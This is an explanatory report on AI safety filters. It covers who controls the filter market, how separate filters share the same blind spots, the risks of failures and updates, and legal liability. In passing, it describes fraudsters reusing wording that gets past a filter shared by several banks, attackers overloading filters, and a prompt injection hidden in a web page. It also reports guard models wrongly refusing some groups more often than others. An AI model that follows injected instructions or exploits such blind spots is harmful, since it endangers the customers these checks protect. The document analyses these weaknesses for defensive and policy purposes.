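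The prices in the acquisitions table can't fill this gap. Forrester thinks the buyers wanted products, skilled staff and a faster way into the market, and that most of all they feared being the only big security company with nothing to offer for AI. For any of these reasons, a company may pay $300 million for a start-up with very few customers.

### How a model developer could shut out rivals

Foreclosure is the use of control over one layer of a market, such as the model, to shut rivals out of the next. *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) gives two examples from Facebook. When Google launched a rival social network, Facebook barred apps that used its interface from connecting to competing networks. It also cut off Vine, a video app that its competitor Twitter had bought.

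Model developers have less power over a simple text filter, because messages and answers already pass through the bank's own systems. Social media is different because the platform delivers posts straight to the user.

The difference shrinks when an agent runs on the developer's own platform, such as OpenAI's Frontier, where companies can build and run what OpenAI calls AI coworkers. If the bank's agent ran entirely on Frontier, its messages and tool calls might never pass through the bank's systems. An outside approval gate could stop a suspicious payment only if OpenAI provided a place to connect it, or if the bank put the gate in front of its own payment system.

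A developer can also copy what outside suppliers sell. According to Ansari, OpenAI's software kit for building agents already includes checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls, and a way to request a person's approval. An independent company's approval gate therefore competes with the one in the kit. A developer may also have better data, since it can learn from attacks on all its customers.

Copying can help safety, because a small business that would never have bought a separate approval gate gets one anyway. But rivals may close, and the developer may then raise the price, let the product deteriorate or withdraw it. Ansari notes, for example, that OpenAI scheduled its platform for testing models to shut down on November 30, 2026. A bank that relied on it would have to move its tests elsewhere.

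Competition law might be slow to help. US law restricts tying, which means making customers who want one product take another as well, but a court must first find that the two products are separate. Singh notes that this was difficult even in the US case against Microsoft, although Microsoft had built its web browser after Windows. A developer could argue that its model and filter are one product. Amazon would find this harder to argue because it charges separately for its filter.

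### Should model developers have to stay out of the filter market?

Singh proposes two rules for social media. The first would make platforms give every middleware supplier access to their interfaces on the same terms. The second would ban platforms from offering their own recommendation algorithms. Facebook would store and deliver posts, but only outside companies could select and rank them.

She favours the ban because she doubts that equal access alone could work. A platform that competes with the suppliers would have a reason to disadvantage them each time it changed its interface, and a regulator would have to check every change. Many users would also stick with the platform's algorithm because they already knew it or were tired of choosing. A platform with no algorithm of its own would have much less reason to treat suppliers unfairly.

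One objection is that the suppliers would merge until a few dominated the new market as well. Singh accepts that this could happen and compares it with what followed the 1984 break-up of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, into seven regional companies and a long-distance business. The industry consolidated again, and by 2020 more than 80 million Americans could get broadband from only one provider.

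Singh argues that the break-up was worthwhile anyway, because the years of competition produced new technology. Independent companies could sell devices that plugged into the telephone network, including modems, which helped bring the internet into people's homes. In one study she cites, patents in fields where AT&T had been active rose by 19% a year compared with patents in similar fields where it had not. She admits that it is hard to prove the break-up caused later inventions, and says that separation would need strict merger control and other rules to prevent another round of consolidation.

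The comparison supports open access for AI filters better than it supports a ban. Modem makers needed the right to connect to the telephone network. Similarly, where agents run on a developer's platform, AI suppliers need a documented place to connect an approval gate on the same terms as the developer's own. The bank could then add an outside check without removing any existing one.

A ban could make AI less safe. Singh accepts that outside algorithms might be clumsy at first and that separation could raise costs, but thinks less concentrated power is worth these drawbacks. Clumsiness is mostly an annoyance in a news feed, but a clumsy safety filter could let through instructions for a serious crime while its supplier was still learning. Even if the model developer had a better filter, it would not be allowed to use it.

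Singh also wants middleware suppliers to take over the checks for forbidden content, as well as the ranking of posts. She imagines that people who want unlimited free speech could choose an algorithm that removes nothing. Doing the same for AI would conflict with mandatory safeguards, which protect people other than the user. If the ban also covered cloud companies, it would remove the second layer of protection that Ansari describes.

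A narrower ban could avoid some of these problems. Developers and cloud providers would keep their mandatory safeguards but could not sell optional filters, such as one that enforces a bank's rules on financial advice. Somebody would still have to decide where mandatory safeguards end, and developers would have a reason to call as many filters mandatory as possible. The ban would also take away OpenAI's free moderation service, or at least its optional parts, from small businesses that can't afford a replacement.

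Supporters of separation could fairly reply that a dominant developer has little reason to improve its filter if nobody can compete with it. But a bank can already add an outside text filter to any model it rents, so a ban would help much less than it might on Facebook. Guaranteeing access for outside approval gates and closely scrutinizing model developers' purchases of filter suppliers would address the most serious risk of foreclosure without forcing anyone to switch off a working safeguard.

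## What happens when many products depend on the same filter?

Guaranteed access would help more suppliers compete, but if many of them build on the same guard model, the banks that buy from them may share its mistakes. A fraudster who finds wording that gets past the filter at one bank could use it at all the others. A customer whose harmless question is refused at one bank might be refused everywhere. And if the banks share a supplier as well as a model, one faulty update could stop all their chatbots at once.

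### Two filters that each miss 5%

A bank can protect itself by buying a second filter and blocking any request that either filter rejects. Suppose each filter misses 5% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one filter doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, 0.25% of harmful requests (5% of 5%) get past both.

In practice, a request that fools one filter is often hard for the other too. The correlation *r* measures this overlap. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two filters miss exactly the same requests. If each filter has a miss rate of *p*, the share of harmful requests that both miss is

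*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *r* = 0.6, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, or 3.1%. That is about twelve times the 0.25% rate for independent filters, and not much better than the 5% rate for one filter alone.

The second filter also adds wrongful blocks. If each filter blocks 1% of harmless requests and these errors are independent, the pair blocks about 2%. For the bank with a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, the results are:

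| | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 50 | 9,990 |
| Two filters, all errors independent | 2.5 on average | 19,880 |
| Two filters, misses correlated at 0.6 | 31 | 19,880 |
| Two filters, misses and wrongful blocks both correlated at 0.6 | 31 | 13,946 |

The first filter wrongly blocks about ten and a half harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. A second, fully independent filter wrongly blocks about 208 for each additional harmful request it stops, because the first has already caught most of the harmful ones. If the two filters tend to miss the same harmful requests but their wrongful blocks remain independent, the figure rises to about 520. At that rate, the second filter is worth having for serious fraud, but hardly for rude answers.

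### Do different products make the same mistakes?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for checks on AI agents' actions. The test included 560 actions that a good check would block. Two chat models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in about 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

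Pairing a judge with a simpler kind of check worked much better. A set of 174 rules that searched the text for dangerous patterns missed 13.4% of the actions by itself, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. A bank might gain more from adding a list of forbidden patterns than from adding a second AI model. But the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for, and nobody in the test was trying to get around them.

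Improving a check's own accuracy may not help it catch what other checks miss. When Yang added an extra pack of rules, the rule set missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but it caught no more of the actions that any team of three judges had missed.

Chat models also share errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies, so filters could share more errors as they improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

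Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but those with the right answer were sometimes outvoted.

There is also evidence that models fail on different prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven small open-weight models and found that 8.5% of prompts drew a harmful response from at least one model, but only 3.5% of those prompts drew one from all seven. If this also holds for larger models, banks that share a filter would still get some protection from using different models behind it.

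Variety isn't always useful. Hu found that some models used as moderators are far too strict and others far too lenient. Llama 3.1 8B missed only 8% of harmful content but flagged 85% of harmless content. Adding it to a lenient filter would catch nearly all harmful content, but it would also flag most harmless messages from the bank's customers.

### The same people and topics blocked

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge, on about 308,000 sentences from the web. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The three pairs of models scored between 0.30 and 0.60, so they often disagreed about individual sentences.

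Even so, all three filters were stricter about the same groups. Among sentences that an older, simpler filter had already flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38% of those mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. MD-Judge flagged 48% and 33%, and Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. All three also flagged mentions of Central Americans unusually often.

Two students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guards flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the guards' usual error rate is probably lower. Web sentences also differ from messages to a bank. But at every bank, a transgender customer who asks how to change the name on her account could plausibly be refused more often than other customers, even if the banks use guard models developed on different continents.

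A shared filter can affect whole topics in the same way. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested OpenAI's free moderation service with material based on Wikipedia articles. The service flagged 2.4% of the material, most often on topics politically sensitive in China and usually for "violence". A small company that uses this service to screen history lessons might never learn which ones its students can't see.

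Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems with shared parts. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives cost as one explanation, since few organisations can afford to build their own systems. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies, for example, used the same service to screen job applications.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each user alone. For example, if two firms hiring from the same pool use the same ranking, the second will undervalue the same good candidates as the first, whereas a different ranking might have found them. The result doesn't transfer directly to filters, because companies don't compete for a limited supply of harmless questions as they do for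 good candidates. But people whom a shared filter misjudges are harmed in a similar way, because other products that use the filter will misjudge them too.

It also matters which parts the systems share. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that shared training data reliably made the same people more likely to receive bad outcomes from every system. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. So two suppliers that start from the same guard model could still sell noticeably different filters, especially if each collects its own training examples.

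Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If the firms chose independently at random, the figure would be 0.3%. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Using several models therefore helps a great deal, but some applicants still get no interview, including some who may be unsuited to the job.

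Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. They also consider how much control people have over their results. A single system may leave people fewer ways to improve them, but it may also be easier to game.

### The shared terrorism database

Technology companies already share their judgements about terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that four companies founded in 2017. In November 2026, it had 44 member companies and Meta chaired its board (GIFCT, 2026). Anthropic and TikTok joined in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026).

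When a member of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash, or digital fingerprint, to a shared database. Other members can then search their own platforms for copies. At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents (GIFCT, 2025).

Critics fear that this arrangement spreads a few companies' judgements across the internet. If one company wrongly labels a video as terrorist propaganda, dozens of others may remove it, and outsiders such as Keller cannot inspect the list to find the mistake. Many entries also require judgement, since a journalist may need to show the same footage that a terrorist group uses to recruit. Of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour, 76% concern the glorification of terrorist acts and only 2% concern imminent threats.

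GIFCT says that adding a hash to its shared database doesn't automatically remove anything, because each member decides what to do with a match under its own rules. But members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. Most of that feedback was positive. Members may have been content with the rest, or may never have checked them. A small site with two moderators has little time to question a match. A working group has since proposed ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

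Sharing has clear benefits when material spreads quickly. In May 2022 a gunman broadcast his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) describes how the streaming site Twitch cut him off within two minutes, but copies spread across other platforms. By the end of 2024 the database held roughly 47,000 hashes labelled for that attack, more than any small site could have collected alone.

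The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, shares a list of known child abuse images for the same reason. Its *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) says the Image Intercept service makes the list available to smaller companies and start-ups. Sharing a list is easier to defend for these images than for the glorification of terrorism, because hardly anyone thinks a website should decide for itself whether to allow them.

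A shared filter can also be harder to get past on a single attempt. If a fraudster sends the same message to ten banks whose filters each miss 5% independently, the chance that at least one lets it through is 40%. If all ten use the same filter, the chance is only 5%, but a message that gets through at one bank gets through at all of them. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. A fraudster who can keep trying new wordings will prefer the shared filter, because any wording that gets through will work at all ten banks.

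One update can then close the gap at all ten banks, and one customer's complaint about a wrongful block could help customers at every bank. But a bad update reaches all ten just as quickly.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers an update to its Falcon software that contained a programming error. Because Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, the error crashed whole computers, more than eight million of them according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

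Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and 2LT International News reports that the disruption affected 1.4 million passengers. Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta recovered slowly because its computer systems were outdated and it had refused help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

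Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging that CrowdStrike had sent out the update with hardly any testing and without trying it on a small group first. CrowdStrike filed its own suit that month, blaming Delta's negligence for the scale of the cancellations and arguing that their contract authorised it to install updates.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence and computer trespass by CrowdStrike, but she did not decide whether the company was at fault. Gizmodo reports that she noted Delta's claim that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says Delta can pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw out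 the most serious allegations, including fraud and product liability.

The most Delta could recover depends on the contract's liability cap. In August 2024, CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put its liability at less than $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That would be at most 2% of Delta's net loss. According to Jones in The Register, Carlinsky said after the ruling that CrowdStrike would at worst owe damages up to the contract's limit, because Georgia law restricts claims that go beyond a contract. Delta said it remained confident in its case.

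Other customers turned to their insurers. United Airlines is suing one of its insurers, Homesite, over a $5 million share of the airline's outage losses and says every other insurer involved has paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

An AI filter that runs on its supplier's machines is less likely to cause this kind of damage. If it crashes, the bank's computers keep working, and the supplier can restore the old version for everyone. The greater danger may be an update that leaves the filter running but changes its judgements. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But the older model wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, and the newer one flagged 4. Test conditions differed somewhat, but Yang attributes most of the difference in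 misses to the change of model.

A bank might not know that its supplier had changed the model. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 throughout one set of tests, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each answer.

A supplier with 200 banks as customers could send each update to two of them first and wait a day. This would catch many crashes, and perhaps some changes in judgement if the two banks compared results. But it would leave the other 198 exposed for an extra day whenever an update fixes a weakness that fraudsters are already using.

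### When the filter stops working

A bank also has to decide what its chatbot does when the filter doesn't respond. The system can fail open, which sends answers to customers unchecked, or fail closed, which stops the chatbot from answering until the filter works again.

Suppose the filter is down for an hour. At a million requests a day, the chatbot receives about 41,700 in that time, about 42 of them harmful. Failing open would let all 42 past the filter instead of the usual two, though the model would still refuse some of them because of its own training. Failing closed would block more than 41,600 harmless requests, perhaps including one from a customer trying to report a stolen card.

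Whether a bank's chatbot should keep running when its safety filter fails depends on what the chatbot is doing. It could keep answering questions about opening hours but stop making payments, since a delayed transfer usually does less damage than a fraudulent one. Running without the filter, known as failing open, is also risky if a fraudster can overload the filter on purpose. When many banks share a supplier, one such attack could remove the check from all of them. If they all fail closed instead, shutting the chatbot down when the filter fails, customers of every bank lose service at once.

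Some systems send uncertain cases to a person, which works only if somebody is there to decide. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every case it referred to a person counted as stopped, and 9.8% if those cases counted as misses.

A bank can avoid part of this dilemma by keeping a simpler filter on its own machines, such as a list of forbidden patterns or an open-weight guard model, and switching to it when the main one fails. The backup shouldn't get updates from the same supplier at the same time, or one bad update could disable both.

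## Who is legally liable when a filter fails?

Even if a bank chooses its filters carefully, they will let some harmful answers through and refuse some innocent customers. The customer's best claim is usually against the bank, because they have a contract and most of the likely losses are financial. Suing the company that made the filter is easier when somebody is hurt, especially in the European Union, where new rules on defective products take effect on December 9, 2026. In the United States, liability depends on older legal principles that courts have only begun to apply to AI.

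### Two failures at the bank

In the mortgage example, the filter passes the chatbot's false claim that a missed payment carries no penalty. Suppose the customer relies on this claim, misses a payment and owes a €200 charge. The bank gave her the false information and is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger about C$800.

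The customer has no contract with the model developer or the middleware supplier, so to claim against either she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care. Courts in many countries rarely find one when the only loss is money. Whether the bank can recover the €200 from its suppliers depends on what it agreed with them.

Suppose another customer writes that a thief is using her card to buy drugs. The filter blocks the message because it mentions drugs, and the thief spends €900 before she reaches the bank by phone. EU payment law requires banks to give customers a suitable way to report a stolen card at any time. If the bank doesn't, the customer isn't liable for the loss unless she acted fraudulently. The bank would argue that its phone line was open, so the case might depend on how long she had to wait and whether the refusal message included the phone number.

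Most wrongly blocked customers lose only a little time, so they have nothing worth suing over. A bank therefore faces more legal risk from a harmful answer than from a refusal, which gives it another reason to set its filter too strictly. Discrimination is the main exception. Tests of three guard models suggest that a filter might refuse transgender customers more often than others. If it does, those customers may have a claim against the bank under equality law even if they lost no money.

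### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products even if they took every care. It covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. But filters change often, and according to the new directive's recitals, or explanatory notes, a product that is substantially modified by an update counts as a new product. A filter first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

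Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany passed its law in October, while Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

Under the new rules, software is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The Directive defines a component as anything built into or connected to a product, so the model and the filter are both components of the bank's chatbot. Anyone who puts their own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, which probably includes a bank with a chatbot under its own brand. The bank could argue that it sells banking services, which the Directive doesn't cover, but the Directive does cover software that a business supplies free of charge in the course of its work.

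An injured customer can claim from the bank. If a defective component made the chatbot defective, the customer can also claim from the component's maker. If that maker is outside the EU, as many of the largest are, the customer can also claim from the product's importer or the maker's authorised representative. When several companies are liable, each owes the customer the full amount, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

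If the bank let customers add their own filters, it would probably not be liable for a defect in one of them. A manufacturer doesn't become responsible for another company's component merely by making it possible to connect one or by recommending certain brands. The customer would have to claim against the filter's maker, which could be a volunteer or a church.

### When is a filter defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", a court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a safety filter seems to fit the description well.

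But a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has plainly malfunctioned, whereas a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests may be as good as any on the market. A court would have to decide how much protection people may expect from such a product. The supplier can't settle the matter by stating the 5% figure in its instructions, because under the recitals a warning does not cure a defect. Its advertising could count against it, since the way a company presents a product affects what people expect. However, the existence of a better filter does not by itself make this one defective.

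A developer or supplier might also argue that the harm came from information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. Its lawyers would no doubt cite a 2021 case in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over an Austrian newspaper column. The column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The injured person could reply that a chatbot's software generates the answer itself, whereas a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice. This reply seems stronger, since the recitals exclude the content of media files and e-books but treat AI systems as products. A dangerous answer could then count as a defect in the chatbot, though no court has settled the point.

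The Directive's biggest limit is the kind of loss it covers. It compensates individuals, not companies, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work.

| What goes wrong | Does the Directive cover it? | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer leads to an injury | Yes | Negligence |
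| An agent deletes a customer's family photographs | Yes, if she can't recover them free of charge | Contract |
| A false answer leads to a €200 mortgage charge | No, because the loss is purely financial | Contract with the bank |
| A blocked message lets a thief spend €900 | No, for the same reason | Payment law |
| A filter refuses one group of customers more often | No | Equality law |
| A supplier leaks customers' conversations | No | Data protection law |

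The Directive therefore covers neither of the bank's two failures, although both are typical mistakes for a bank's filter. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will owe compensation for injuries even without proof of fault, but not for lost money. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear any losses from its AI agent. The Directive matters much more for a chatbot that talks to depressed teenagers or gives advice about medicines.

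### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a customer deep in debt tells the bank's chatbot that he wants to die, the model gives a harmful reply, the filter passes it, and the customer injures himself. He has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. But the bank and its suppliers hold all the technical evidence, including the logs, the filter's settings and the test results.

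If the claimant can show that his claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to compile what it has into new documents. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

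Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when a case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure. The injured person then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, without explaining how the model works. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

A log showing that the filter checked the reply and scored it as safe would help the victim, but only if somebody kept it. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act will generally require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, although banks follow their own record-keeping rules. A business could therefore lawfully delete the best evidence before the victim has found a lawyer.

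### How a supplier can defend itself

The maker of a component is not liable if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. This defence could be very useful to suppliers of guard models that apply a written policy. If the bank's policy left out self-harm, the supplier can say that the filter followed the bank's instructions. A supplier whose filter uses a fixed list of harms has made more of the decisions itself, so its defence is weaker unless the bank switched off the relevant category.

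Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defence if the defect was caused by a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, while they still controlled the product. A supplier that learns of a new attack in March and hasn't fixed the filter by June could therefore be liable.

A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. This is difficult for filter suppliers to argue, because published tests show many of their products' weaknesses.

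An injured customer can still claim in full from the companies even if an attacker contributed to the harm, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the chatbot then follows. But customers who trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions and then follow them may get less or nothing, because they are themselves at fault.

The bank and its supplier can agree a liability cap between themselves, but no contract can limit what they owe the injured person. The Directive also lets a small software company and its customer agree that the customer won't try to recover the compensation from the company. This may help a start-up sell filters to a large bank, but the bank would then bear the whole loss, so it may prefer a supplier big enough to share it.

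Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the defects. A bank that downloads a free guard model from a non-profit group could therefore share the compensation only with the model developer, and only in some cases. It's less clear whether the exemption covers guard models that Google, Meta or OpenAI give away, because these models also support the companies' businesses, and some of the licences restrict what users may do. Januschewsky, who develops software, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify, but isn't sure.

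### The AI Act and the withdrawn directive

The AI Act allows authorities to fine companies, but it doesn't compensate victims. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name is a "provider". A business that uses a system is a "deployer", and the bank could be both.

Article 25, in the amended text reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deals with systems that pass through several hands. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether people qualify for credit. A business becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that brings, if it does any of the following:

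- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

A bank's chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours isn't high-risk. If the bank started using it to assess loan applicants, the bank would become the provider. The original provider would then have to hand over technical documents, explain known weaknesses and allow access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so model developers have an obvious reason to include this in their terms.

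Anyone who supplies a filter or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The agreement could help a bank find out what its filter misses, which suppliers are not always willing to disclose. A filter supplier could itself become the provider if it substantially modified a high-risk system. An adapter that changes the model's parameters seems more likely to count as a substantial modification than a filter the original provider planned for.

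None of this applies yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also made breaches of these duties to cooperate punishable by fines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards; only one had appeared by then.

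The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove fault in national courts, including for some losses that the product rules leave out. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The Act doesn't help a person who wants compensation, because its fines go to public budgets, though her reply is a reasonable objection to more safety rules.

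Part of the renewed interest comes from accidents with AI agents. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that some of the debate concerns harm during testing, before a system is on sale. The Product Liability Directive would be hard to apply to such a case, since a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it neither placed on the market nor put into service.

### Suing a supplier in the United States

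Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on US law, describes an unofficial "liability wall" around software. Developers disclaim responsibility in long contracts, injuries are hard to trace to something intangible, and lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases because it is hard to say what a careful programmer would do. The essay predicts that AI will break down this protection. It wrongly describes AI as exempt from Europe's new software rules.

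A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused her harm. As in Europe, courts usually reject such claims against strangers when the only loss is money, so the mortgage customer would again have to seek compensation from her bank.

When somebody is injured, section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives a claimant a way to reach the filter's supplier. The *Restatement* is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, and judges often follow it. The section concerns a company that agrees to do something for one party that it should recognise as necessary to protect another. If it does the work carelessly and the other person suffers physical harm, it is liable to that person in any of three situations:

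- its carelessness increased the danger
- it had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person
- somebody relied on its work

Courts have applied the same idea to safety inspections. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), a hoist fell at a building site, killing or injuring the workers on it. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had inspected the site, even though the workers had never hired the insurer.

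A filter that misses a message usually leaves the customer no worse off than having no filter, so the claimant would probably have to use one of the other two grounds, of which reliance is the more promising. If the bank dismissed its human reviewers because the supplier had promised complete protection, the supplier's carelessness left customers with no protection. The supplier could answer that section 324A is about services and that it sold software. That answer is more convincing if the bank runs the filter on its own machines than if the supplier operates and updates it every day.

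Claimants can also sue under product liability law. Under the later *Restatement* on products, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the company played a substantial part in building it into a product and doing so made the product defective. Selling a sound component that somebody else uses badly is not enough. For design defects, as Hyperdimensional explains, courts now mostly weigh a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Claimants often point to a safer alternative design, and a rival filter that caught twice as many harmful replies at the same price would be good evidence.

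### Character.AI and Workday

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading test of component liability for AI so far. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on its Character.AI app, killed himself in 2024. She also sued Google, alleging that it supplied technology for the app and helped integrate it.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing protections for children, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was at fault.

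The ruling is more worrying for model developers than for middleware suppliers. Garcia alleged that the app had too few safeguards, and a company that sold its maker a working filter would have added one. But a supplier that helps a customer choose settings, writes the customer's policy and tests the finished chatbot takes a substantial part in building the product, which could increase the supplier's legal risk.

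In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company that made the screening software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and didn't get any of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software, because the software allegedly did part of their job by rejecting candidates. She distinguished this from software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling found that it had.

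A filter that turns away a bank's customers might play a role similar to the one Workday allegedly played. The similarity is closer if the filter is a guard model that itself decides which messages are harmful than if it is a list of forbidden words that the bank wrote. However, US job discrimination laws expressly mention employers' agents, and a customer suing over a bank's chatbot would need a different law, which may not mention agents.

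### A federal shield for filters

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites that carry users' posts. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects companies that give others "the technical means to restrict access" to obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable" material. Ethan Zuckerman relied on this provision in his case against Meta.

In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), Zango, whose software showed people advertisements, sued Kaspersky for making a security program that blocked that software. A federal appeals court in California ruled that the law protected Kaspersky from the suit. The protection was so broad that one judge worried security companies could abuse it to block competitors.

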